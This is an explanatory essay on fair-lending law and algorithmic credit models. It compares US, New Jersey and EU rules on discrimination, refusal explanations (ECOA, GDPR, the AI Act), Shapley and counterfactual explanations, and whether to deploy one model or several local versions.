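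A lender can't avoid the choice so easily. If the wrong is classification, the lender can't use separate cut-offs for different racial groups, even when they help the poorest applicants, but it can use a model that ignores race and produces a large gap between groups, as long as nobody designed it to do so. If the wrong is subordination, the lender has to remedy the gap, and may have to look at race to do that.

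Each view has trouble with some of the cases. Antisubordination requires someone to decide which groups are in a lower position and when they no longer are. xAI raised this objection against Colorado when it asked whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. Antisubordination also gives no simple answer when a correction has mixed effects. In the fintech audit, a blind model helped Black borrowers but overcharged women.

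Anticlassification gives clearer instructions, but someone still has to collect data on race to discover whether a lender is secretly using it. It also doesn't settle whether choosing a race-blind model for its group effects counts as classifying people by race. Some supporters of anticlassification think it does, because race influenced the choice. Others, like Scalia in 1989, seem to think a rule that treats every individual alike doesn't classify anyone, even if its author hoped it would help one group.

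The mobile-network example is uncomfortable on both accounts. The correction doesn't help the 150 low-income members of B on other networks, though they were supposed to benefit. The 200 low-income members of A on those networks lose out because of a trait that matters only as evidence of other people's race, rather than because of their own race.

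## Giving reasons for a refusal

That model still refuses 350 low-income applicants because they are on the wrong network. A US lender has to offer them reasons even if they don't ask. A European lender can usually wait until they ask, but may then have to give a fuller explanation.

### What a US notice must contain

Under ECOA, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, its notice must give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The reasons must be specific. Under the passage of Regulation B quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a lender cannot give as its reason that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

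Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must give its principal reasons. There is no fixed number, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Each reason must be a factor the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the lender refused an applicant because of her car's age, it must say so, even if she can't see the connection with repaying. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

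The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires US lenders to disclose a credit score they relied on and the main factors that lowered it. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. A lender also cannot tick the nearest item on Regulation B's sample form. According to the copy of the form's instructions on CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

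The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons however complex the model, so a lender that could not work out its reasons could not lawfully use the model. A second circular, in 2023, covered decisions based on unusual data. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

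The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the Bureau did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice.

The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, not from the circulars, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among the regulation's topics after the 2026 amendments. A lender that argued its model was too complex to explain would still lose, because the commentary requires the actual reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to understand. The 2023 circular's point about shopping is less secure, because a lender could argue that "purchasing history" is no vaguer than "length of residence", and a court would have to decide.

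### What European applicants can ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the lender relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

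Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have given these articles more force. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains the first, *SCHUFA* (2023), named after a German credit agency. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. Companies that only sell scores can therefore be required to give explanations too. By similar reasoning, a lender probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever its model recommends.

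In the second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weighting. The information it sent her even suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check them against.

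The Court of Justice held that the applicant had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide the explanation however complex its model is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see.

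The new Consumer Credit Directive goes further in one respect, because its right to an explanation applies whenever an assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Borrowers can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, doubts that these rights will help consumers much. A lender can review a refusal by running the same model again and having someone confirm the result.

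Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment, but a person can use it only if she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. Other EU law usually does so for consumer loans, so Article 86 is likely to matter more to people refused a job or a mortgage by a human who relied on a score.

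The right in Article 86 already formally exists. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and nothing in the 2026 amendment changes that date for Article 86. The amendment postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

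A lender could, however, argue that Article 86 does not cover its existing credit model until it redesigns the model, perhaps in 2028 or later. Under Article 111, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III takes effect only if the systems' design changes significantly after that. The lender would still have to give explanations under the GDPR and the directive.

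Colorado's replacement AI law will require businesses to explain unfavourable automated decisions from 1 January 2027, unless the court order in xAI's case delays enforcement. The law will probably change more for employers than for lenders, who have had to explain refusals since the 1970s.

| Law | Who can get an explanation | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Refused applicants | In the notice, or on request after it | Specific principal reasons |
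| GDPR | People subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | On request | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumers whose assessment involved automated processing | On request | The assessment, its logic and its risks |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a decision based on a high-risk system harmed them | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
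| Colorado's 2026 law | People who get an unfavourable automated decision | From 1 January 2027 | The unfavourable decision |

### Comparing an applicant with someone else

Every method of computing the reasons for a refusal needs a point of comparison, because the applicant's data alone are not enough to explain it. For example, "Your credit history is too short" makes sense only by comparison with some longer history.

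A lender might give applicants 10 points for each year of credit history, subtract 1 point for each percent of available credit they are using, and set the pass mark at 50. An applicant with 4 years of history who is using 70 percent of her available credit would score 40 minus 70, or −30. For each input, the lender can subtract a reference applicant's points from hers.

| Reference applicant | Credit use | History | Main reason |
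|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants (40%, 8 years) | −30 | −40 | Short history |
| Average of those just above the pass mark (25%, 7.5 years) | −45 | −35 | Credit use |
| Average of approved applicants (15%, 8.5 years) | −55 | −45 | Credit use |

The results differ because her history is unusually short for an applicant, while her credit use is unusually high for a borrower. The commentary to Regulation B allows the first two comparisons and any other method that gives substantially similar results. The commentary doesn't mention the third comparison, so a lender that uses it should check that its result usually matches one of the others, as it does here.

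So two lenders that use the same scoring model can send the same applicant different main reasons, and both can comply with the law. This hardly matters when the model has two inputs, because the notice would list both. When a model has hundreds of inputs and the notice lists four reasons, the choice of reference group can determine which reasons the applicant sees. A lender could even choose a reference group that keeps an embarrassing input out of the top four.

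### Shapley values

Point differences work for a scorecard because each input adds or subtracts its own points. In a more complex model, the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose the score also drops by 20 points when an applicant both uses more than half of her available credit and has less than five years of credit history. It isn't obvious which input those 20 points belong to.

Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised the use of these values in machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. The calculation starts from the reference applicant, changes one input at a time to the real applicant's value, and records how much the score changes at each step. It does this in every possible order and averages the results for each input, which splits any joint effect evenly among the inputs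 that produce it.

Starting from the average applicant, changing credit use first costs 30 points. Changing history then costs 60, because it also triggers the penalty. In the other order, history costs 40 and credit use costs 50. The averages are 40 points for credit use and 50 for history, which add up to the whole difference of 90. In general, the value for input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

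where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. Without the penalty, the formula gives the same point differences as the table.

Twenty inputs can be arranged in more than two quintillion orders, so software relies on shortcuts and samples. It also needs values for the inputs it hasn't changed yet. It can take them from the reference group regardless of the other inputs, but this can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Or it can use values that are realistic given the inputs already changed. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020) that this second method can credit an input the model never uses, because it correlates with one the model does use. A US lender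 should avoid the second method for notices, since Regulation B allows only factors the lender actually scored.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what change would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing its model. The Court of Justice suggested something very similar in the Austrian case.

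In the scorecard example without the penalty, the applicant needs another 80 points. Paying off all her cards would gain her only 70, so a notice that names credit use as the main reason could lead her to pay them off and still be refused. She would pass with no card debt and one more year of credit history, with 40 percent credit use and 9 years of history, or with her present credit use and 12 years of history. The lender has to choose which of these to tell her. The first is probably the most useful, but the lender can only judge that by guessing what she can afford.

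In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined the guesses lenders make when they tell applicants what to change. A recommended change can have side effects. For instance, an applicant who takes a better-paid job may lose points for time with her employer. The model may also have changed by the time she reapplies. Because the lender chooses which of the possible explanations to give, it has considerable power over what applicants do next.

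A lender can send an applicant both a list of reasons and a counterfactual. Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a refusal, so a counterfactual alone might not satisfy it. In Europe, a list of reasons might not be enough, because the CJEU's press release on the Austrian case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a duty to explain how the company used someone's data as well as which data it used.

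### How far to trust the computed reasons

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues, compared six popular explanation methods and found that they often ranked different inputs as most important to the same decision, or differed on whether an input had helped or hurt. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper had run into this at work, and many had no principled way to resolve it. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as in the example with two reference groups. But an applicant who reads that her credit history was the problem has no way of knowing that another standard tool would have given a different reason.

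Reasons also vary between equally accurate models. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Marc-Etienne Brunet, Ashton Anderson and Richard Zemel, 2022) used Shapley values on three datasets for risk assessment. It found that explanations for the same person were inconsistent, and sometimes contradictory, across models with very similar overall performance. This is legally acceptable because the notice only has to describe the model the lender used, but it means applicants can easily misunderstand a reason. If an applicant is given "credit use" as the reason, that describes how one model treated her, and an equally good model might have refused her mainly for making too many recent applications.

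A dishonest lender can go further and make the tools hide what its model does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a model that decided on real German credit applicants by gender alone. LIME and SHAP both feed a model invented applicants and measure how its output changes, so the researchers added a detector that recognised invented applicants and judged them by an innocuous input. The tools then mostly reported that input as the important one, though LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A lender would have to do this deliberately, and its code would be strong evidence of intent, but a regulator who sees only the explanations could miss the deception.

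The most relevant test for lenders had more encouraging results. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, tested tools from seven companies, including SolasAI and Stratyfy, on models built from credit bureau data. The researchers changed the inputs a tool had identified and checked whether the predicted risk moved more than when they changed inputs at random. Some tools passed even on complex models. But they didn't all identify the same inputs, and changing the few they identified was often not enough to get the applicant approved. The results depended heavily on how the lender used the tool, so a lender can't assume that a well-known product will give good reasons for the lender's model without running a similar test.

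### Does a simpler model cost fairness?

A lender could avoid most of these problems by using a model simple enough to explain directly. But Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that, under certain assumptions, any simple model can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group.

A simple model here is one that sorts people into blocks by some inputs and ignores the rest, as a short decision tree does. Suppose 800 people apply for 200 loans, and the lender knows how long their credit histories are and whether they have paid their rent on time.

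| Credit history | Rent record | Applicants | Members of B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Good | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Short | Good | 200 | 60 | 80% |
| Long | Poor | 200 | 80 | 55% |
| Short | Poor | 200 | 140 | 30% |

A simple rule uses only credit history. People with long histories repay 75 percent of the time on average, so the lender chooses 200 of those 400 by lot. A slightly more complex rule also uses rent records, but only for people with short histories. Those who have good rent records repay 80 percent of the time, so the lender chooses them first.

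| Rule | Loans repaid | Loans to B |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 150 | 45 |
| Rent records for short histories only | 160 | 60 |
| Both inputs for everyone | 190 | 10 |

The second rule does better than the first on both counts, as the theorem guarantees. But few lenders would settle for it, because using both inputs for everyone gets 30 more loans repaid. B would then get only 10 loans, fewer than under the simple rule. The theorem shows that some better model exists, but not that the model a profit-seeking lender would choose is fairer.

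The effect of the second rule also depends on the number of loans. If the lender made 600 loans, the second rule would give B 150 of them and the simple rule would give B 190. One change that never does worse on repayments or loans to B is to first approve the 10 members of B with long histories and good rent records, then fill the other places by lot from the remaining people with long histories. With 200 loans, about 151 would be repaid and 49 would go to B. The theorem allows models that use group membership this way, but an intent-based standard forbids it.

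Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result is more worrying for a lender that prefers simple models, because it shows that simplifying a model can create a reason to discriminate. Among people with long histories, 80 percent of those in A and 59 percent of those in B would repay, so a lender that knows only the length of an applicant's history has a financial motive to ask about her group. If the lender also had her rent record, knowing her group would not improve the prediction.

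Both results assume that people with identical inputs repay at the same rate regardless of group, and that the lender knows the true repayment rate of each type of applicant. They also assume that the disadvantaged group makes up a smaller share of the types more likely to repay. The first assumption failed for Black borrowers in the fintech audit, and a lender using a complex model trained on limited data rarely knows the true repayment rates.

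The theorem also doesn't cover every model that people can understand. A scorecard that gives points for every input can be easy to explain without sorting people into blocks. Cynthia Rudin has argued that such models are usually as accurate as opaque ones on data of this kind. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released records on home-equity borrowers as a challenge to researchers in explainable machine learning. Rudin's team entered a model that combined inputs into a few subscores and then combined the subscores. It was easy to follow, and it predicted missed payments about as well as the best opaque models they tried. That dataset had only 23 inputs, which FICO had already prepared. A lender with hundreds of raw inputs might lose more accuracy with an understandable model, but it should train both kinds and compare them before assuming so.

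None of these laws requires a simple model. If the fairest acceptable model is complex, the lender can keep it and put more work into identifying and testing the reasons for each refusal.

### When a fairness correction changed the outcome

Suppose the lender adopts the alternative model from its search and refuses a member of group A whom the old model would have approved. She was refused partly because the lender wanted a smaller gap between groups, but the lender doesn't seem to have to mention this in the notice. Regulation B requires the lender to state which factors in the scoring system led to the refusal, not why it chose that system. If her short credit history lowered her score the most, "length of credit history" is a true and sufficient reason.

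Separate cut-offs are different, because the applicant's group would affect the decision. If the lender approved members of B in the 50 percent risk grade and refused her in the same grade, her group would be a principal reason for the refusal, and a lender must disclose its actual reasons. The duty to explain doesn't create the lender's problem, since an intent-based standard already forbids separate cut-offs, but it would force the lender to reveal that violation or commit another by leaving her group out of the notice.

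The mobile-network model falls between these. A low-income applicant might learn that the lender refused her because of her income and her phone network. That is accurate, and the commentary's car example suggests that a puzzling reason is acceptable if it is true. But she may well ask a lawyer why her phone network matters, and the lender has no good answer. A lender that expects to send honest notices therefore has another reason to keep such inputs out of its model.

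European applicants might be entitled to a fuller explanation. A correction for group effects could count as one of the "principles actually applied", but the Court was describing how a company uses the applicant's own data, and the lender chooses between the two models before using that data. No ruling seems to settle this. The lender could easily add a sentence saying that it compares models for their effects on different groups, but in the United States that sentence could help a member of group A who wanted to sue.

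### When a true reason reveals a proxy

In the divided city, the lender refused all 1,000 applicants from the south because of their address. Each would get a notice giving "area of residence" as the reason. That could prompt someone to ask what the area has to do with repaying, when it only tracks group membership. The rule against hiding odd reasons forbids a lender embarrassed by the input from giving a more respectable reason instead. If the student lender Earnest had named the college default rate in its refusal notices, applicants might have challenged that input much earlier.

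Of the 1,000 people who received the same reason, 800 belong to B and 200 to A, but none of them can tell this from their own notice. A lender or regulator with estimates of applicants' race could count how often each reason appears in each group's notices. This takes little work and can identify inputs worth examining, though a reason that appears more often in B's notices may also reflect a real difference in income or debt.

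European law can expose the use of a protected characteristic more directly, because applicants can learn which of their data a company used, even if those data had little influence. The Vienna court's expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. Someone who finds her sex on such a list can start to build a direct discrimination claim. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for guidelines to ensure that explanations always give people enough information to recognise a violation of their rights. It also wants companies to send explanations without being asked, as US lenders do with refusals.

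Neither approach works well when many inputs each carry a little information about race. Suppose 100 inputs each lower the average score in group B by one point. Together they lower it by 100 points, but none is likely to be among anyone's four principal reasons. A European list of all 100 would be complete but would not show the applicant their combined effect. Disclosure rules may even encourage lenders to use many weak proxies, because a lender that replaces one obvious proxy with dozens of weak ones makes much the same decisions and sends refusal letters that look less suspicious.

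## Deciding between one model and several versions

The hypothetical lender now has a blind baseline model, a blind alternative that approves 780 applicants from group A and 640 from group B, and a way to compute the reasons for a refusal. It still has to decide which model to run in each place, and whether one could serve everywhere. A single system passes only if it meets three conditions:

- In every place, its inputs and the lender's purpose in choosing them satisfy the intent-based rules.
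- Under every effects-based rule, no available alternative defeats it.
- In every place, the lender can give refused applicants truthful reasons of the kind the law requires.

In Europe, a court can also reject a model that has no alternative if the harm it does is disproportionate.

The second condition covers only alternatives the lender could lawfully use. A plaintiff in New Jersey can't win by proposing separate cut-offs for each racial group, because intent-based rules forbid them. But the plaintiff can propose a model that would be unlawful in Europe, since European law doesn't cover loans to people in New Jersey. So a lender that drops an input everywhere to satisfy one place's intent-based rule may face an effects claim in another place where the input would have narrowed a gap.

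### Contradictions and differences of strictness

Two laws contradict each other only if one requires what the other forbids. If one merely permits an input that the other forbids, the lender can satisfy both by leaving the input out.

When two laws contradict each other, the lender has no lawful option only if both cover the same applicant. Otherwise, it can run a separate model for each law. For its American loans, the laws that overlap this way are federal and state law.

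Federal law usually prevails in such a conflict. The CFPB's *§ 1002.11 Relation to state law* leaves state laws in force if they protect applicants more than ECOA does, but overrides them to the extent that they require or permit something ECOA forbids. It also overrides state bans on using age in a statistically sound scoring system. In 1990, the Federal Reserve Board applied the same principles to an Ohio law and decided that lenders there could use age in credit scoring despite the state's ban. A lender unsure which law prevails can ask the CFPB to decide.

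### Inputs that differ from place to place

| Input | Who may use it | Where the law restricts it | Does leaving it out satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | US lenders, if it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over | EU credit, unless objective criteria justify it | Yes, but it may widen a gap between other groups |
| Sex | Life insurers in most US states | Individual insurance prices in the EU, and credit in the US | Yes, but it can be expensive where competitors still use it |
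| Marital status | Lenders in Great Britain, if the effect on women or men is justified | US credit scoring | Yes |
| Nationality or immigration status | US lenders, under Regulation B | EU credit, unless objective criteria justify it, and some US state laws | Yes |

ECOA itself permits the use of age, as OpenJurist's copy of the statute shows, so the CFPB could not simply remove that permission. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires any scorecard that gives points for age to give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many as the most favoured younger group.

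A lender can comply with every rule on age by ignoring it, but this may hurt another group. Suppose 300 applicants in New Jersey have short credit histories. Of these, 190 are under 25 and default at a rate of 10 percent, while 110 are older and default at 40 percent. A model without age assigns all 300 the average risk of 21 percent, so a lender with a cut-off of 15 percent refuses them all. With age as an input, the lender could approve the 190 younger applicants, of whom 150 belong to group B and 40 to group A.

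A plaintiff could offer that model as a less discriminatory alternative, and New Jersey could not forbid its use of age. The lender could fairly reply that it would also have to approve the applicants over 62 with short histories, who default more often. It would have more trouble arguing that it left age out to keep one model for Europe and America, because that reason concerns convenience rather than creditworthiness. Following the strictest rule on inputs is therefore not always the safest choice.

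According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the *Test-Achats* ban on pricing insurance by sex covers every contract made from 21 December 2012. Until then, every member state had allowed life insurers to price by sex. Insurers may still record customers' sex, use it to estimate total reserves, and consider it when interpreting medical tests, since normal haemoglobin levels differ between men and women.

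An insurer that brings an American model to Europe also has to review the inputs that correlate with sex. Under the guidelines, such an input is acceptable if it is a risk factor in its own right. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if men drive more powerful cars, but it may not base the price on the driver's height or weight.

The insurer could also follow the European rule in the United States and stop pricing by sex, but it might lose customers and more money than it can afford. Suppose men cost it $600 a year in claims and women $400, and it charges everyone $500. If competitors charge women $400, its female customers have a good reason to leave, and it will lose $100 a year on each man who stays. In the EU, competitors may not charge women less because of their sex.

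Marital status causes less trouble. Regulation B requires lenders to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, but lenders may consider marital status to work out their own legal rights, for example when a spouse has an interest in property that secures the loan. A lender making unsecured loans can usually ignore marital status.

The closest thing to a required input also concerns marriage. A US lender that considers credit history must count accounts the applicant shares with a spouse. If she asks, it must also count accounts in the name of a spouse or former spouse that accurately reflect her own creditworthiness. None of the other laws compared here clearly forbids using this information. The lender can add a step for counting these accounts to its American application process without changing the European one.

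Regulation B also lets lenders consider immigration status, such as whether an applicant is a permanent resident or on a student visa. Refusing someone for not being a US citizen is not automatically national origin discrimination under the regulation. But the EU directive and New Jersey law both prohibit discrimination by nationality, and Massachusetts objected to Earnest's rule on green cards. A lender can satisfy all of them by leaving citizenship and immigration status out of its model, though it may then know less about its chances of recovering the money if a borrower moves abroad.

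A lender needs data on race and sex to defend itself in New Jersey but mostly may not ask US applicants for them. These rules don't contradict each other, because New Jersey doesn't require lenders to ask, and Regulation B would let them ask if the state did. The lender may need different application forms in Europe and America, but it can still use the same blind model.

### The contradiction alleged in New Jersey

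In its lawsuit against New Jersey's rule, the Mortgage Bankers Association claims there is a real contradiction because race-conscious choices are the surest way to avoid liability. According to Romero, the association also objects that a claimant can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and doesn't have to show that a gap is large.

These features make the rule stricter and more expensive to follow, but not impossible. A lender can instead justify its gap, though this is a less certain way to avoid liability.

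The association has a stronger argument if the lender knows of an alternative model. If a federal court treated switching to that model as intentional discrimination, New Jersey could be requiring what ECOA forbids, and federal law would override that part of the state's rule. The lender could then keep its baseline model and would again have only one law to follow, but it might still face claims over what it did before the ruling.

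The association also points to a line in the rule that lets an interest in diversity, or in wider access for underrepresented groups, justify a challenged practice. If this line permits something ECOA forbids, federal law would override that permission, but it's hard to see why that would invalidate the rest of the rule. The association, however, wants the court to strike down the whole rule, or at least the parts on housing and home lending, and also claims that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

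### Four designs compared

Suppose the lender's engineers also train a model with a penalty for the approval gap, and it is identical to the alternative they found by searching. The fourth design is the baseline with separate cut-offs, so it approves applicants in the 50 percent risk grade only if they are members of B. The lender has reviewed and approved all the inputs.

| Design | US intent-based rules | New Jersey's effects-based rule | EU and UK discrimination law | Reasons for refusal |
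|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline (800 from A, 600 from B) | Passes. Settled | Probably fails if the lender knows of the alternative. Disputed | Not direct discrimination. Settled. May be hard to justify as proportionate. Disputed | Passes. Settled |
| Alternative found by searching (780 and 640) | Probably passes. Disputed | Passes unless someone shows a better one. Disputed | Probably passes. No court has considered such a model | Passes. Settled |
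| The same model, trained with a group penalty (780 and 640) | Less likely to pass. Disputed | Same as above. Disputed | Same as above, if the lender may use the group data. Disputed | Passes. Settled |
| Separate cut-offs (800 and 650) | Fails. Settled | Smaller gap, but breaks the state's ban on intentional discrimination. Settled | Usually direct discrimination. Mostly settled | An honest notice reveals the violation. Mostly settled |

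No design passes every test as a matter of settled law. Separate cut-offs are the easiest to rule out. The baseline has the strongest position under federal law, but in New Jersey its legality depends on whether a court would excuse the lender from giving up 4.8 percent of its profit. If it would, the baseline passes everywhere in the United States.

The second and third designs differ only in how the lender used data on group membership, so an auditor who saw only the finished model couldn't tell them apart. The lender should search among finished models unless the penalty produces a clearly better one, because the penalty adds legal risk.

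### Three ways to deploy

The lender can run one model everywhere, built to the strictest rules. It can use a common model with local cut-offs or inputs. Or it can build a separate model for each place.

| | One model everywhere | Common model with local changes | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building and testing | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Profit lost by using the alternative | Lost everywhere | Lost only where the lender uses it | Lost only where the lender uses it |
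| Data for training | All places together | Mostly all places together | Each place alone |
| Particular legal risk | A plaintiff offers an alternative with an input the lender dropped for another place | A plaintiff uses one version as evidence against another | The same, with less reliable tests |

One model is the cheapest to maintain, but the lender then bears the cost of the strictest rule in every state. Suppose the lender earns $20 million a year, 5 percent of it in New Jersey. Using the alternative everywhere would cost about $960,000 a year, while using it only in New Jersey would cost $48,000. A New Jersey version would save $912,000 a year, minus the cost of building, testing and defending it. According to Romero, the mortgage bankers say that lenders with business in other states may need a separate New Jersey rulebook, which adds to their costs.

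The saving shrinks as more states adopt strict rules. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which broadly supports the new Regulation B, warns lenders that the regulation moves much of the risk of effects claims to the states. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state enforce its lending and housing discrimination laws more actively. If strict states came to produce 60 percent of the lender's profit, a separate version for them would save only $384,000 a year.

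A local cut-off is the simplest change, since the score stays the same, but it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose the lender tries to narrow the gap in New Jersey by approving everyone in the 50 percent risk grade. That adds 150 people from A but only 50 from B, because most of B's refused applicants are in the riskiest grade. Approvals rise to 950 for A and 650 for B, and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.68. The lender would also expect 100 more defaults. The alternative, which changes the inputs, works better here.

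Each extra version also needs its own tests. One engineer described to Black and colleagues a two-by-seven grid of groups, which gives 14 comparisons for one model and 42 for three versions. Even if no real gaps existed, tests at the usual 5 percent level would flag about two of the 42 by chance. The lender also has to check that each version's refusal reasons are accurate.

Separate models are also trained on smaller samples. Suppose the lender has 100,000 past loans, 5,000 of them in New Jersey, and wants to know how often a certain kind of borrower defaults. If such borrowers make up 1 percent of the total, in New Jersey as elsewhere, and default at a rate of 10 percent, the standard error of the estimated default rate is about one percentage point with all the data and about four with New Jersey's alone. A model trained on so little data may appear to have a smaller gap only by chance.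 Separate models make sense for places with very different credit records or loan products, but not for neighbouring states whose laws differ.

### When one version becomes evidence against another

If the lender runs the alternative in New Jersey and the baseline in Massachusetts, a refused applicant in Massachusetts no longer needs an expert to build a hypothetical alternative, because the lender already uses a real one. This use is stronger evidence than a log of rejected models, because it shows that the lender not only considered the alternative but thought it good enough to risk its own money on.

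US courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove fault by showing that the defendant took precautions after an injury. But this rule wouldn't help the lender if the New Jersey version was already running when it refused the applicant in Massachusetts. Courts can also admit evidence of later precautions to show that they were feasible, if the defendant disputes this, and much of the argument over alternatives is about feasibility.

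The lender can still defend itself if the alternative performs differently in the two states. For example, it might narrow the gap among applicants in New Jersey but not in Massachusetts, or cause many more defaults in Massachusetts. The lender should test both models in both states before launch. Otherwise, its only defense may be that New Jersey's law required the alternative, which is a weak argument in Massachusetts, where an effects claim may also be possible.

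Using several versions can also help an applicant with the opposite complaint. If the New Jersey version rejects a member of group A, she could show that the lender's model in a neighboring state would have approved her, and argue that race was the only reason for the difference. If the lender used the alternative everywhere, she could not make this comparison, though she could still request the old model in the lawsuit. But the lender would then face intent-based claims even in states where it had no effects-based duty to switch.

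It seems best for the lender to use the alternative wherever an effects claim is plausible, not just where it is certain. That would include Massachusetts and New York as well as New Jersey. Even then, a state-by-state split would be hard to maintain, because the Fair Housing Act's effects standard may cover home-improvement loans in every state. Unless the profit at stake is large, one model for all the lender's US loans may be easier to defend.

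For Europe, the lender can start from the same model but test it on European applicants and separately review nationality, residence and close substitutes for protected characteristics. If the model passes, the lender doesn't need another version just because the legal tests have different names.

### What to write down

When a model has a disparate impact, many lenders already write a memo for regulators to justify it, and this memo could hold most of the evidence. One participant told Black and colleagues that the memo describes the model, lists its variables and reports its performance and test results. It also records whether the lender found any viable alternatives and, if so, why it didn't use them.

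A lender with several versions should add a page for each place. The page should list the inputs that differ, the law or business reason for each difference, and how every version performed on that place's applicants. If the lender dropped an input because another place restricts it, the page should show whether restoring it would narrow any gap. The lender also has to record which version it used for each application, or it can't later prove that its stated reasons were true.

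The memo should also show when the lender set its tests, when it chose the model, and who made the choice. A memo written after a complaint is unlikely to persuade anyone.

The lender's reason for choosing the alternative is the hardest part of the note to write. Writing "to approve more members of group B" would give useful evidence to a member of group A who wanted to sue. It would be safer for the lender to write that it set a minimum standard of performance, that each input has its own connection to repayment, that one cut-off applies to everybody, and that it chose the qualifying model with the smallest unnecessary gap because of New Jersey law. The lender would still be admitting that it considered group effects, but it would also be documenting its legal duty and the limits it observed.

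The lender shouldn't leave out the group effects and pretend it switched for accuracy. The log would show that the alternative is slightly less accurate. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation. An invented reason for the disputed choice between two blind models could therefore be much stronger evidence of intent than the true reason.

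Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, but applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA. The lender should keep each version, with its test data and memo, for at least five years after the last decision it makes with that version.
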